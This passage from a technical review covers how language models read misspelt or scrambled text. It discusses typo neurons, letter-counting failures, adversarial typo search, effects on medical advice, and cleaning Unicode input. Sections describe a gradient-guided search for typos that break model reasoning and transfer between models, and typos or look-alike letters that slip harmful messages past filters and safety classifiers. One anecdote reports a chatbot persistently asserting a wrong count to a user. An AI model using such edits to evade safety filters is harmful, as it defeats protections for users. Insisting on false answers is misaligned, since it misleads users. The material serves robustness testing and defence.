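A neuron that becomes more active on "you / neg" may be responding to the wrong letter or just to the extra token. To separate the two, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the altered word's tokens and the position just before the answer. They did the same for clean definitions and for correctly spelt ones split into as many tokens as the typo version. The neuron's score is

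Δ = s(typo) − max[s(clean), s(split)],

where each s is an average activation. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.7 on split words and 0.8 on typos. It responds mainly to the splitting, and its score is only 0.1. A neuron that averages 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.6. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models all had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also had many in the last fifth of their layers, while Gemma 2, especially the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters, had many in the first fifth and few in the last. With 16 typos per definition, the number in Gemma 2's late layers rose too.

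Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the early and late layers correct typos using nearby tokens and the middle layers using the wider context. They took these roles from earlier research on what layers at different depths do, and their own experiment did not measure which tokens each neuron used. The score also compares raw activations across layers, so a layer with generally larger activations could contain more typo neurons for that reason alone.

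A high score doesn't mean that a neuron helps, because the typo may have disrupted it. For each Gemma 2 model, Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that it answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. In the correct cases, more typo neurons were between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. In the wrong cases, the two larger models had more of them in the early layers. Some of Gemma's early typo neurons may therefore reflect disruption rather than repair, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot tell the two apart.

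### Removing the typo neurons

If these neurons only correct typos, switching them off should lower accuracy on misspelt text and leave accuracy on clean text almost unchanged. Tsuji and colleagues tested this by setting the neurons' outputs to zero. The next table gives the results for one typo per definition. Before the neurons were switched off, every model had an accuracy of 1.00 on clean text, so its retention equalled its accuracy on misspelt text.

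| Model | Clean, neurons removed | Misspelt, before | Misspelt, neurons removed | Retention, before | Retention, neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 69% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 90% | 91% |
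| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 95% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 96% | 91% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the removal lowers accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelt text, but also from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean text. Retention hardly changes, so the model handles typos about as well as before relative to its reduced accuracy on clean text. Retention also hardly changes in Gemma 2 27B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it rises slightly in two other models.

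The typo neurons matter for the task, since removing the same number of random neurons lowered clean accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in every model except Llama-3.2-1B, where it fell by 9. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure.

Qwen2.5 provides the best evidence of some specialisation. In three of its four sizes, removing the selected neurons lowers retention by 5 to 7 points, whereas removing random neurons barely changes it. But the researchers ran each experiment only once. Removing random neurons from Gemma 2 9B raised its accuracy on misspelt text from 0.93 to 0.96, so a change of a few points isn't necessarily evidence of a mechanism for typos.

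### Attention heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues also looked for attention heads that behave differently when a word is misspelt. For each head, they used KL divergence to measure how far its attention weights were from a uniform distribution over the available tokens. They compared typos with clean and split text, as they had for neurons. The heads that changed most spread their attention more widely. The researchers take this as a sign that these heads correct typos by drawing on the wider context.

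Damage could produce the same pattern. Chan and colleagues studied induction heads in GPT-2, which help the model continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and attending to the token that followed it. Adding typos tended to increase the spread of attention more in heads with higher induction scores (rank correlation 0.31). One possible reason is that a misspelt word no longer matches its earlier occurrence, so the head has no clear target.

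Removing the heads gave weaker evidence that they help correct misspelt words than removing the neurons did. Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 1.5% of heads with the largest changes, then the same number of heads chosen at random.

| Model | Misspelt, before | Typo heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
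| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

In the two larger Gemma models, removing random heads reduced accuracy more than removing typo heads. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing typo heads reduced accuracy on clean text from 1.00 to 0.46, a slightly larger drop than on misspelt text, so the large loss on misspelt text is weak evidence of a specialised mechanism. In the Llama 3 models, removing either group reduced accuracy on misspelt text to 0.17 or less, so the comparison is not very informative.

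Individual attention heads seem to play different roles. The researchers examined how heads in Gemma 2 9B responded to the definition "not refined or processed", with "processed" misspelt as "pbrocessed". One head in layer 5 linked words with related meanings, which could help the model identify the misspelt word from "refined". Another head, in layer 2, normally responded to sentence boundaries, and the researchers conclude that the typo disrupted it.

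### Scrambled words with and without context

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied word form and context separately. They took words of at least ten letters, each with its own token in Llama 3's vocabulary, from reading-comprehension passages. They scrambled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each word's inner letters. For example, scrambling five of the ten inner letters in "relationship" gave "relatinioshp". They also replaced between none and all of the other words with underscores. Including the unscrambled words, this made 25 combinations, which they tested on instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

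Their measure, the Semantic Reconstruction Score or SemRecScore, compares hidden states at the same layer L:

SemRecScore(L) = cos(h_original(L), h_scrambled(L)).

Here h_original is the hidden state at the original word's single token, and h_scrambled is the one at the scrambled word's last token. Busigin and Pinter later used the same kind of comparison for correctly spelt words split into several tokens.

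At the first layer, the scrambled word's hidden state was unrelated to the original's, but the two grew more similar with depth. By the last layer, the similarity was close to 1 for words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled, but only about 0.5 for fully scrambled words. Unrelated words can also have a similarity above zero, so 0.5 does not mean that the model recovered half the meaning.

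The amount of context made almost no difference to the scores, even for fully scrambled words in the 3-billion-parameter model. With a quarter of the letters scrambled, scores dropped slightly only when all context was removed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on word form.

The experiment's design makes that result more likely in two ways. First, long words resemble few other words, so their letters usually identify them without context. Short words such as "form" and "from" would be a harder test. Second, the words after the scrambled one cannot affect the hidden state at its last token, so blanking them could not have changed the score. A model can still use those words later when it generates its answer.

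To validate the score, Wang and colleagues tested whether versions of a word with lower similarity to the original also changed the model's predicted continuation more, as measured by KL divergence. They compared pairs of scrambling levels, and the proportion of comparisons that fit this pattern approached 100% for the widest gap in scrambling. But that gap is between the fully scrambled word and the unscrambled one, which is identical to the original and so has a similarity of 1 and a divergence of 0. Almost any measure would pass this check. Pairs in which both words are scrambled, but to different degrees, are better evidence.

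In the 70-billion-parameter model, unlike the smaller two, the similarity between heavily scrambled words and the originals fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models come to treat such words as unrelated to the originals. The hidden state may instead be changing to represent the next token, as Kaplan and colleagues proposed for a similar decline with split words.

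They also measured how much a scrambled word's last token attended to the word's own tokens. This attention rose with the amount of scrambling, and a small set of heads accounted for much of it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two heads in the lowest layer attended to the word's tokens only when the word was scrambled.

These may just be the heads that join split words. An unscrambled word in this test is a single token, while a scrambled one usually becomes several, so its last token can also attend to the word's earlier tokens. A control with correctly spelt split words, like the one Tsuji and colleagues used, would help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues did not remove the heads either, so the result doesn't show that the model depends on them.

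The study contrasts the models with an account of human reading from earlier research. In that account, people recognise words mainly by their form, as long as the first and last letters stay in place, and context speeds up recognition. For example, "The nurse gave the patient a" prepares a reader for a word like "medicine". When scrambling makes the form unreliable, people depend more on context, but the models' scores showed no such shift. The comparison is indirect because research on human reading often measures eye movements and reading speed, which have no direct equivalent in the similarity of hidden states.

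### Similar outputs can hide different changes inside

Chan and colleagues traced six kinds of perturbation through four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. Replacing 30% of the tokens in GPT-2's input with random ones moved the output 0.577 away from the clean output on their scale from 0 to 1, and replacing 30% of the words with random words moved it 0.569. Negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 for clean text to 8.57 for random tokens and 7.38 for random words. The two perturbations would seem equally harmful if judged only by how far they changed the output.

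The hidden states differed too. Chan and colleagues estimated their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring hidden states vary. For each of N hidden states, they found the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and calculated

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

If the second neighbour is always 10% farther away than the first, d is 1/ln(1.1), or about 10. If it is only 5% farther away, d is about 20. Random tokens raised the estimate of d more than any other perturbation. Typos and random characters lowered it in GPT-2's early layers.

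A change in dimension shows that the perturbation rearranged the hidden states, but not that the model lost the meaning. Two perturbations can affect the model differently and still produce similar outputs, and the measure doesn't identify what went wrong. Typos also add tokens, which may account for part of the change.

Chan and colleagues also used activation patching, one head at a time, to look for heads that could undo the damage. Patching improved the predictions more for heads that tend to copy, that is, to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to (rank correlation 0.74 for random tokens). They do not claim that copying causes the recovery, because these heads may have more influence on the output in general. They also could not run this test on typos, because it requires both texts to have the same number of tokens.

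None of the six models has more than about 1.5 billion parameters, and the analysis of attention heads covers only the 144 in the smallest GPT-2. The text came from one collection of Wikipedia articles, and the models were tested only on predicting it, not on answering questions. Larger models are usually more robust to typos, so their internal responses may also differ.

### A dedicated mechanism or ordinary reading

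A model could get the right answer from damaged input without any mechanism for correction. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested this with two small transformers that have attention but no feed-forward layers. They trained the models only on clean number sequences whose steps grow by one each time, such as 46, 47, 49, 52, 56. They then replaced some of the numbers and had the models predict the next number in the sequence.

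The larger model, which has ten layers, was right 94.9% of the time when a tenth of the numbers were replaced by zeros, and 67.0% when three tenths were. It had never seen a damaged sequence in training, so it can't have learned a procedure for repairing them. The undamaged numbers often gave enough information to identify the rule. However, a zero contains no trace of the number it replaced, whereas "youneg" still contains every letter of "young". The experiment therefore shows how a model can use context, but doesn't test whether it can recognise a word from its letters.

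Garg and Beck also tested whether the ability depended on one layer. They made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every earlier position, did this for each layer in turn, and averaged the results. With 30% of the numbers replaced, average accuracy was 65.0%, close to the original 67.0%. This doesn't rule out one important layer, because the average would also have been 65% if changing one layer had lowered accuracy to 47% and changing any of the other nine had made no difference.

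They extended the work to five instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using damage that included shuffled inner letters. They replaced hidden states from the damaged text with those from the clean text. The replacements mattered most at the damaged words in early layers, then at other positions in later layers, and finally at the position where the answer begins.

Information also moves this way when a model reads clean text, so the shift is not evidence of a special repair process. The test required the clean and damaged versions to have the same number of tokens. Scrambling a word usually changes that number, so the results come from an unusual group of misspellings.

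Other results suggest that models detect damaged text early. On science questions, a simple classifier could tell damaged prompts from clean ones using the hidden state after the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 depending on the model. However, detecting damage does not mean recovering the intended text. When letters were shuffled, the hidden states were often about as similar to the clean ones for wrong answers as for right ones. A high similarity score, such as SemRecScore, may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly.

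Current evidence suggests that models handle most misspellings with the same components they use for other text. These include components that join word pieces, so models do not rely on context alone. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that for long words, the pieces matter more than the surrounding sentence. Given the falls in retention in Qwen2.5, some neurons may specialise in typos, but no study has found a component that matters only for misspelt text. These measurements do not cover models that first write out a corrected question, because that correction happens in the output.

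A more decisive experiment would remove a component and test the model on four versions of the same questions.

| What the component does | Clean words | Correctly spelt split words | Misspelt words | Key words blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling only | No change | No change | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Joins word pieces | Little change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |
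| Uses context | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

Tsuji and colleagues had already built the first three versions, but they reported the effects of removing neurons and heads only for clean and misspelt definitions.

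## Finding the tasks and systems where the equivalence fails

A model can keep most of its average score on altered text and still fail badly on particular tasks, because some tasks need more than the recovered word and because a finished product often contains other programs that process the same text without recovering the word. The table gives an order for the search, roughly from the test that takes the least effort to the one that takes the most.

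| Where to look | Example | Comparison that exposes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks about letters | Counting the e's in "seventeen" | The same task with words in place of letters |
| Inputs with little redundancy | A dose, an account number, a variable name | Edits to ordinary words |
| Edits chosen to do harm | The four typos that most disturb the model | Four random typos |
| Advice to a particular person | A patient's message with typing errors | Two runs on the unaltered message |
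| Systems with several components | A search index that misses a misspelt product name | Each component tested alone |

### Tasks about the letters themselves

When a model rejoins the pieces "y / o / u / n / g", the hidden state at the last piece comes to resemble the one for the single token "young". That state mainly helps the model predict the text that follows, which rarely depends on how "young" is spelled. Recovering the word therefore gives the model roughly the same information as the clean text would, and it knows about the letters only what it learned in training.

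*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models can write out a word's letters in order but lack enough information about its individual letters. Writing out a word resembles reciting a familiar sequence. To count a particular letter, a model must also compare each letter in the word with it and keep a running total.

A typo can change the correct answer to a letter-counting question. "Strawberry" contains three r's, but "strawbery" contains only two. A model that reads "strawbery" as "strawberry" may answer three, so the ability to recognise misspelt words, which helps it on other tasks, causes an error here. Testers therefore have to work out a new correct answer for every altered word. Retokenisation leaves the correct answer unchanged, and Zheng and colleagues found that splitting words into single characters improved letter counting in Llama-3.1-8B.

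A low score on letter tasks could also mean that the model misunderstood the instructions. To check for this, *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) pairs many of its letter tasks with word tasks. For example, it pairs deleting every copy of a letter from a word with deleting every copy of a word from a sentence. The models tested had 7 to 132 billion parameters. Most could spell common words, but they did much worse at editing letters than at editing words. Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words.

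Later benchmarks show that the problem persists in many models. *CharBench* (2025), which tests how well models count and locate letters, reports an average accuracy of 50.3% across commercial and open models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that the accuracy of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models at counting letters was close to random guessing (33%). The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". A model that does this would score well on a test in which most words contain the letter once, so testers should check the distribution of a model's answers as well as its accuracy.

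The newest results are less uniform. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for prompts that included four worked examples.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Say whether a string contains a given letter | 99.4% for DeepSeek-R1-32B |
| Give the length of a string | 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% for Qwen3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters |
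| Count the single-character edits between two strings | 89.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, at most 43.0% for the others |
| Copy the text between two character positions in a long document | 6.75% for GPT-OSS-20B, at most 0.5% for the others |

The last task requires a model to count through documents averaging more than 2,000 characters, which few people could do reliably in their heads. Larni and colleagues recommend leaving such work to an ordinary program.

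Larni and colleagues also examined how tokenisation affects the length task. Without worked examples or a reasoning mode, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words with one token to 46.2% for those with six or more. Random strings of letters were easier than English words. The tokenisers cut the random strings into pieces of about 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English. The researchers conclude that longer pieces hide more of the letters.

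That can't be the whole explanation, because a single token such as "terminal" hides all eight of its letters, yet the models gave the right length for 43 of 44 single-token words. They may have learned the lengths of common words and make mistakes when they have to add up the lengths of several less familiar pieces. For example, Gemma 4 31B counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and is split into "unde / cl / ared". Words with many tokens also tend to be longer and rarer, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

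*Byte Language Models* (2026) reports CUTE scores that better fit the idea that tokens hide letters from models. Five sets of scores, apparently from models with subword tokens, range from 51.7% to 81.8% for spelling real words and from 17.3% to 31.5% for inserting letters, but are at least 99.0% for spelling random strings. The other five sets, apparently from models that process single bytes, are at least 99.0% on all three tasks.

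Giving a model information about spelling doesn't solve every letter task. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about each token's spelling to its vector, which improved letter counting by 14.8% and finding a letter at a given position by 5.9%. Accuracy at reversing words stayed at 0% because the models kept writing them forwards.

Reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings read the same in both directions. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four worked examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt included none.

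*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a widely shared video from September 2026 that shows a similar gap between spelling and counting. ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but kept giving the number of e's as three instead of four. Its replies identified the underlying model as GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee said that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. This is an anecdote about one word and one older model, so it doesn't show how often current models miscount.

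### Inputs with little redundancy

Numbers lack the redundancy that lets readers recover most damaged words. Every five-digit string is a valid number, so a wrong digit always produces another number, and readers can seldom tell from the rest of the sentence which one the writer meant. Names can have the same problem, since "Marta" and "Maria" differ by one letter.

Some codes include a check digit calculated from the other digits. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, lets a program detect any single wrong digit. The program can't tell which digit is wrong, so the best response is to ask for the number again.

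Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that typos in maths problems do more harm when they hit a number. They swapped two neighbouring characters in a tenth of the words in GSM8K problems and tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among 237 answers that had been right on clean text, 77% became wrong if a swap hit a number and 33% if none did. The share of damaged tokens made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for damage to numbers.

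Swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, which changes the correct answer, so much of the 77% is not a failure of semantic robustness. The 33% is a better guide to how often these models misread damaged words, and a test that mixes altered digits with damaged words will exaggerate the effect of typos on maths.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Typos in the information needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while typos in an equally long irrelevant passage lowered it by 2.5. The needed information may have included numbers, so the first figure probably has the same flaw. The second figure still shows that typos do little harm in text that doesn't affect the answer.

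They also gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 problems with errors typical of scanned documents, where software confuses similar-looking characters. The model solved 91% of these, compared with 95% of the clean problems and 79% of those with swapped characters, even though the scanning errors broke words into more pieces. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pieces were more familiar to the model. Another possibility is that a scanning error such as "l5" for "15" is recognisable as an error, whereas "51" looks like an ordinary number.

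With program code and technical names, the opposite risk is that the model corrects a spelling it should keep. HTTP, the protocol behind web pages, has a field called "Referer", a misspelling of "referrer" that became part of the standard. A model that writes "Referrer" in a program has identified the intended word, but other software won't recognise the field. A tester can look for such mistakes by including deliberately odd names in a program and checking whether the model copies them exactly.

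Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how a model handles these inputs. If a message gives a dose as "5O mg", with the letter O in place of a zero, the model can reasonably read it as 50 mg and point out the error. If a slip turns 50 mg into 60 mg, the number itself shows no sign of the error. Testers should therefore separately count the cases where a model answers correctly, asks for confirmation, or uses a wrong value without warning.

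### Typos chosen to do harm

Random typos often hit words that barely matter. To find out how much damage the same number of typos can do, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, built a program that searches for harmful ones. It changes a question Q so as to raise the probability of a target response T, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss,

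L(T | Q) = −log p(T | Q),

where p is the probability that the model gives T in response to Q. If that probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

The program chooses each typo in four steps:

1. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss responds to small changes in the input, to find the most influential words.
2. It makes a batch of candidate questions, each with one typo in one of those words. The typo can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
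3. It runs the model on every candidate and calculates the loss.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The table compares four chosen typos with random ones on GSM8K.

| Model | Clean | Random typos | Chosen typos | Retention, random | Retention, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 | 90% | 62% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 101% | 75% |
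| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 | 98% | 69% |

Random typos hardly affected Gemma-7B and Vicuna-33B, so a tester who used only random typos would have missed the weakness. Deliberately chosen typos did more damage as their number increased, with Mistral-7B's score falling to 38.6% with one and 19.2% with eight.

The search needs access to a model's weights, but the typos it finds also work on other models. The typos used on Vicuna-33B came from a search on Mistral-7B. With eight typos, the same method lowered the score of the larger Mixtral-8×7B from 68.5% to 53.4%. Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not fully protect it.

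These numbers cover only models from 2024 or earlier. The search is also indirect, because it makes a refusal more likely instead of looking for a wrong answer. A more direct search might find worse typos, so a model that does well against this one could still be vulnerable. Testers comparing models should give each the same number of edits and candidates, because a longer search usually finds more damaging edits.

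*MSCR* (2025) reports the closest newer result, using a search that replaces whole words instead of letters. On GSM8K, the search lowered the accuracy of 11 of 12 models by more than 20% and that of half of them by more than 30%. The worst affected, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, lost 49.89%. On MATH500, a harder set, every model lost more than 10%. Larger models within a family generally lost less. Some of the new words may have changed the correct answer, so the losses may overstate the models' weakness.

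Zhu and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, with random typos. When they replaced a letter with its keyboard neighbour in a tenth of the words, the model's average score over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning turned off. With a high reasoning setting, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. The average includes GSM8K, where some typos altered numbers. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary typos can still harm newer models, and typos chosen by a search would probably harm them more.

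### When errors change the advice

A model may understand every word of a misspelled message and still respond differently than it would to the correctly spelled version, because the errors suggest something about the writer. Spelling mistakes are probably more common in some parts of its training text, such as informal forums, where the replies also differ. This matters most when the model gives advice, because what it infers about the writer can affect what it recommends.

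Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, looked for such changes in medical advice. According to MIT News, Gourabathina had been swapping gender cues in patient notes when she noticed that formatting errors, such as extra spaces, also changed the models' responses.

The researchers used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a summary of the patient's case, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each text in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces and more dramatic language. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. Llama-3-8B then classified each answer by whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a further resource such as a test.

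Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate at which answers changed between repeated runs on the original text, to allow for random variation. The table shows the remaining rate of change for the advice on managing at home, in percentage points averaged over the four models.

| Change in advice | Typos | Extra spaces | Dramatic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 7.0 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Change towards less care | 1.0 (not significant) | 3.6 | 6.5 |
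| Change towards less care that clinicians' answers contradicted | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.9 |

Typos changed the advice in both directions, with no significant overall shift towards less care. But extra spaces made the models more likely to recommend managing at home and less likely to recommend seeing a clinician. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

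The same models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, most of them based on medical licensing exam questions. Typos lowered their accuracy by 7.0 points and extra spaces by 8.7. In simulated multi-turn conversations, the losses were 6.5 and 9.1 points.

The researchers chose typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology. They did not test whether the models inferred this about the writer, and ordinary misreading could also explain the changes in advice. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the model to restate the symptoms before giving advice. If the restatement is accurate but the advice still changes, misreading is unlikely. Another useful control is a correctly spelt message in which the patient mentions trouble with computers or English.

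The results for the dramatic messages need more caution than those for the typos and spaces. A simple program added the typos and spaces, but Llama-3-8B rewrote the dramatic messages and may have made the symptoms sound more or less serious. All four models are now old, so the method is more useful to a tester than the exact percentages.

It would help to know whether the same changes affect doctors. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that, in follow-up work then under review, changes in style or tone did not affect clinicians' judgement. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians and models on altered patient cases, but its format changes turn a case into a conversation or a summary, which may hide clinical information. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of typos.

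### Systems whose components process the text differently

A chat assistant often includes other systems besides the main model. A search index may supply documents, a classifier may decide which department receives a message, and a filter may block certain content. Each processes text in its own way, and the main model's robustness does not extend to them.

The problem is clearest with a basic keyword index, which stores the words of each document and looks for exact matches. A customer who asks about a "refnud" therefore gets no documents about refunds. The main model would have interpreted the question correctly, but it never receives the relevant text. Other kinds of search can also fail, including the search engines that Boucher and colleagues attacked and the sentence matching by hidden states that Ghosh and Jyothi tested.

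The effect on the whole system can be large. Suppose the index finds the right document for 98% of clean questions and 70% of misspelt ones, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has that document and never without it. The system then answers about 93% of clean questions correctly (0.98 × 0.95) and 67% of misspelt ones (0.70 × 0.95). A test that always gave the model the right document would show no loss.

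Filters can fail in the same way. Alexander and colleagues note that people have long used look-alike letters to get past spam and phishing filters, and more recently hate-speech filters and detectors of AI-written text. The risk is greatest when the filter can't recognise an altered word but the main model can, because the system then acts on content that the filter was supposed to stop.

Even a classifier that uses the main model's hidden states can miss harmful messages when they are misspelt. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a classifier trained on clean text to recognise harmful messages from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary typos, averaging 3.3 character edits per message, lowered its AUROC by only 0.55 percentage points, but most of the new errors were harmful messages whose scores fell below the alarm threshold.

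Typos can make a detector miss harmful messages without changing its AUROC. Suppose three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, three harmless ones score 0.4 or less, and the alarm threshold is 0.65. If typos lower each harmful score by 0.1, every harmful message still ranks above every harmless one, so the AUROC stays at 1. But the third message now scores 0.6, and the detector misses it. Testers should therefore measure missed cases at the threshold the system uses. Researchers have also reported that unusual segmentation can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

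A component that changes the text before it reaches the main model can do more harm than the original typos. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B repair misspelt passages and questions from BoolQ before answering. Accuracy fell from 73% without the repair to 13% with it, because the repair step rewrote information the questions depended on. To find the source of such a failure, a tester needs a record of the exact text each component received. The tester can then give the main model the original text to see whether it could have answered without the repair.

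## Making a model or a system more robust

The table lists repairs roughly in order of the resources they require, starting with changes to the text before it reaches the model and ending with repairs that need a new or converted model.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the characters | Invisible characters, look-alikes, styled letters | Damage to some legitimate text |
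| Correct the spelling | Typos, especially in keyword search | Wrong "corrections" of names and codes |
| Put retokenised examples in the prompt | Unusual tokens | A longer prompt, and control over its tokens |
| Fine-tune on varied input | Unusual tokens or typos, depending on the data | Training data and a short training run |
| Pretrain on varied tokenisations | Unusual tokens | A full training run, and worse prediction of ordinary text |
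| Change the tokeniser or read bytes | Tokens that hide letters or break up under noise | A new or converted model |

### Cleaning the characters

Unicode often allows several encodings of the same visible text. For example, é can be one code point or an e followed by a combining accent. Normalisation replaces such variants with a single form. The NFC form merges only encodings that the Unicode standard defines as equivalent, such as the two versions of é. NFKC also turns styled characters into plain ones, so a full-width Ｔ or a circled Ⓣ becomes an ordinary T.

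Neither form removes a zero-width space or changes a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, so each needs a separate step. In the example below, ◦ marks a zero-width space, the letter in brackets is Cyrillic, and the first T is full-width.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| None (text as received) | Ｔhe yo◦ung sw[а]n lfet the lake. |
| NFKC normalisation | The yo◦ung sw[а]n lfet the lake. |
| Removal of invisible characters | The young sw[а]n lfet the lake. |
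| Mapping of look-alike letters | The young swan lfet the lake. |
| Spelling correction | The young swan left the lake. |

Spelling correction comes last because a dictionary lookup fails on a word that still contains an inserted character, such as "yo◦ung". Normalising again after removing invisible characters also helps, since one of them may have separated an e from its accent.

Removing hidden characters fully reverses their effect if it restores the exact original string, because the tokeniser then produces the original tokens. Qwen3-30B, which solved 43.4% of maths problems with one hidden character per letter, would return to 94.1%, its score on unaltered text. Asking the model to rewrite the text first is slower and less reliable.

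In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenisers and tested them on questions written in styled Unicode characters. The model with XGLM's tokeniser, which applies NFKC normalisation, lost 11% of its accuracy, while the other 13 lost between 51% and 61%. On English spelling and grammar errors, which NFKC doesn't change, the XGLM version did about as well as the average model. However, its tokeniser can't represent styled text, so the model can't detect or produce the styling.

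### When cleaning damages legitimate text

NFKC can change quantities. It turns 10² into 102, and 5½ into 51⁄2, which looks like fifty-one halves. NFC leaves both unchanged, so it is the safer choice for text with measurements or formulas.

Removing every invisible character damages text in several writing systems. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) inside words to keep two letters from connecting. The Persian for "a letter" (*nāme'i*) and "names of" (*nāmhā-ye*) can have the same letters in the same order and differ only in the position of this character, so removing it makes them the same string. Indic scripts use the zero-width joiner (U+200D) to control how consonants combine, as in the usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri". Many emoji also depend on this joiner. The emoji for a woman scientist consists of a woman, a joiner and a microscope, and removing the joiner leaves two separate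 pictures. Khmer uses the zero-width space to mark possible line breaks in text without spaces between words.

A more careful program looks at the neighbouring characters, so it can remove a joiner between two Latin letters but keep one between Persian letters or emoji. Someone can still misuse joiners by adding unnecessary ones to Persian text.

Similarly, a program should replace look-alike letters only in words that mix alphabets. This repairs "sw[а]n" and protects the Russian word сор ("litter"), which consists entirely of Cyrillic letters that resemble the Latin c, o and p. Replacing every look-alike would turn сор into "cop". But the rule would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, and it could turn the formula αx into ax if the program's list of look-alikes pairs the Greek α with the Latin a.

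### Correcting spelling

A simple spelling corrector considers dictionary words c that resemble the typed string t and chooses the one with the highest value of

P(c) × P(t | c),

where P(c) is how common the word is and P(t | c) is the chance of typing t when c was meant. Suppose "left" occurs 400 times per million words and "felt" 200 times. One swap of neighbouring letters turns "left" into "lfet", but "felt" needs two. If each swap has a chance of one in a thousand, "left" scores 2,000 times higher than "felt".

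The same formula explains why correctors change unusual names. If the dictionary lacks "Smyth", then P(Smyth) is zero and the corrector changes it to "Smith", however carefully the writer typed. Correctors can also change technical terms, product codes and established misspellings such as the HTTP field "Referer". A developer can reduce this risk by adding known names to the dictionary and having the corrector skip any string that contains digits or appears inside program code.

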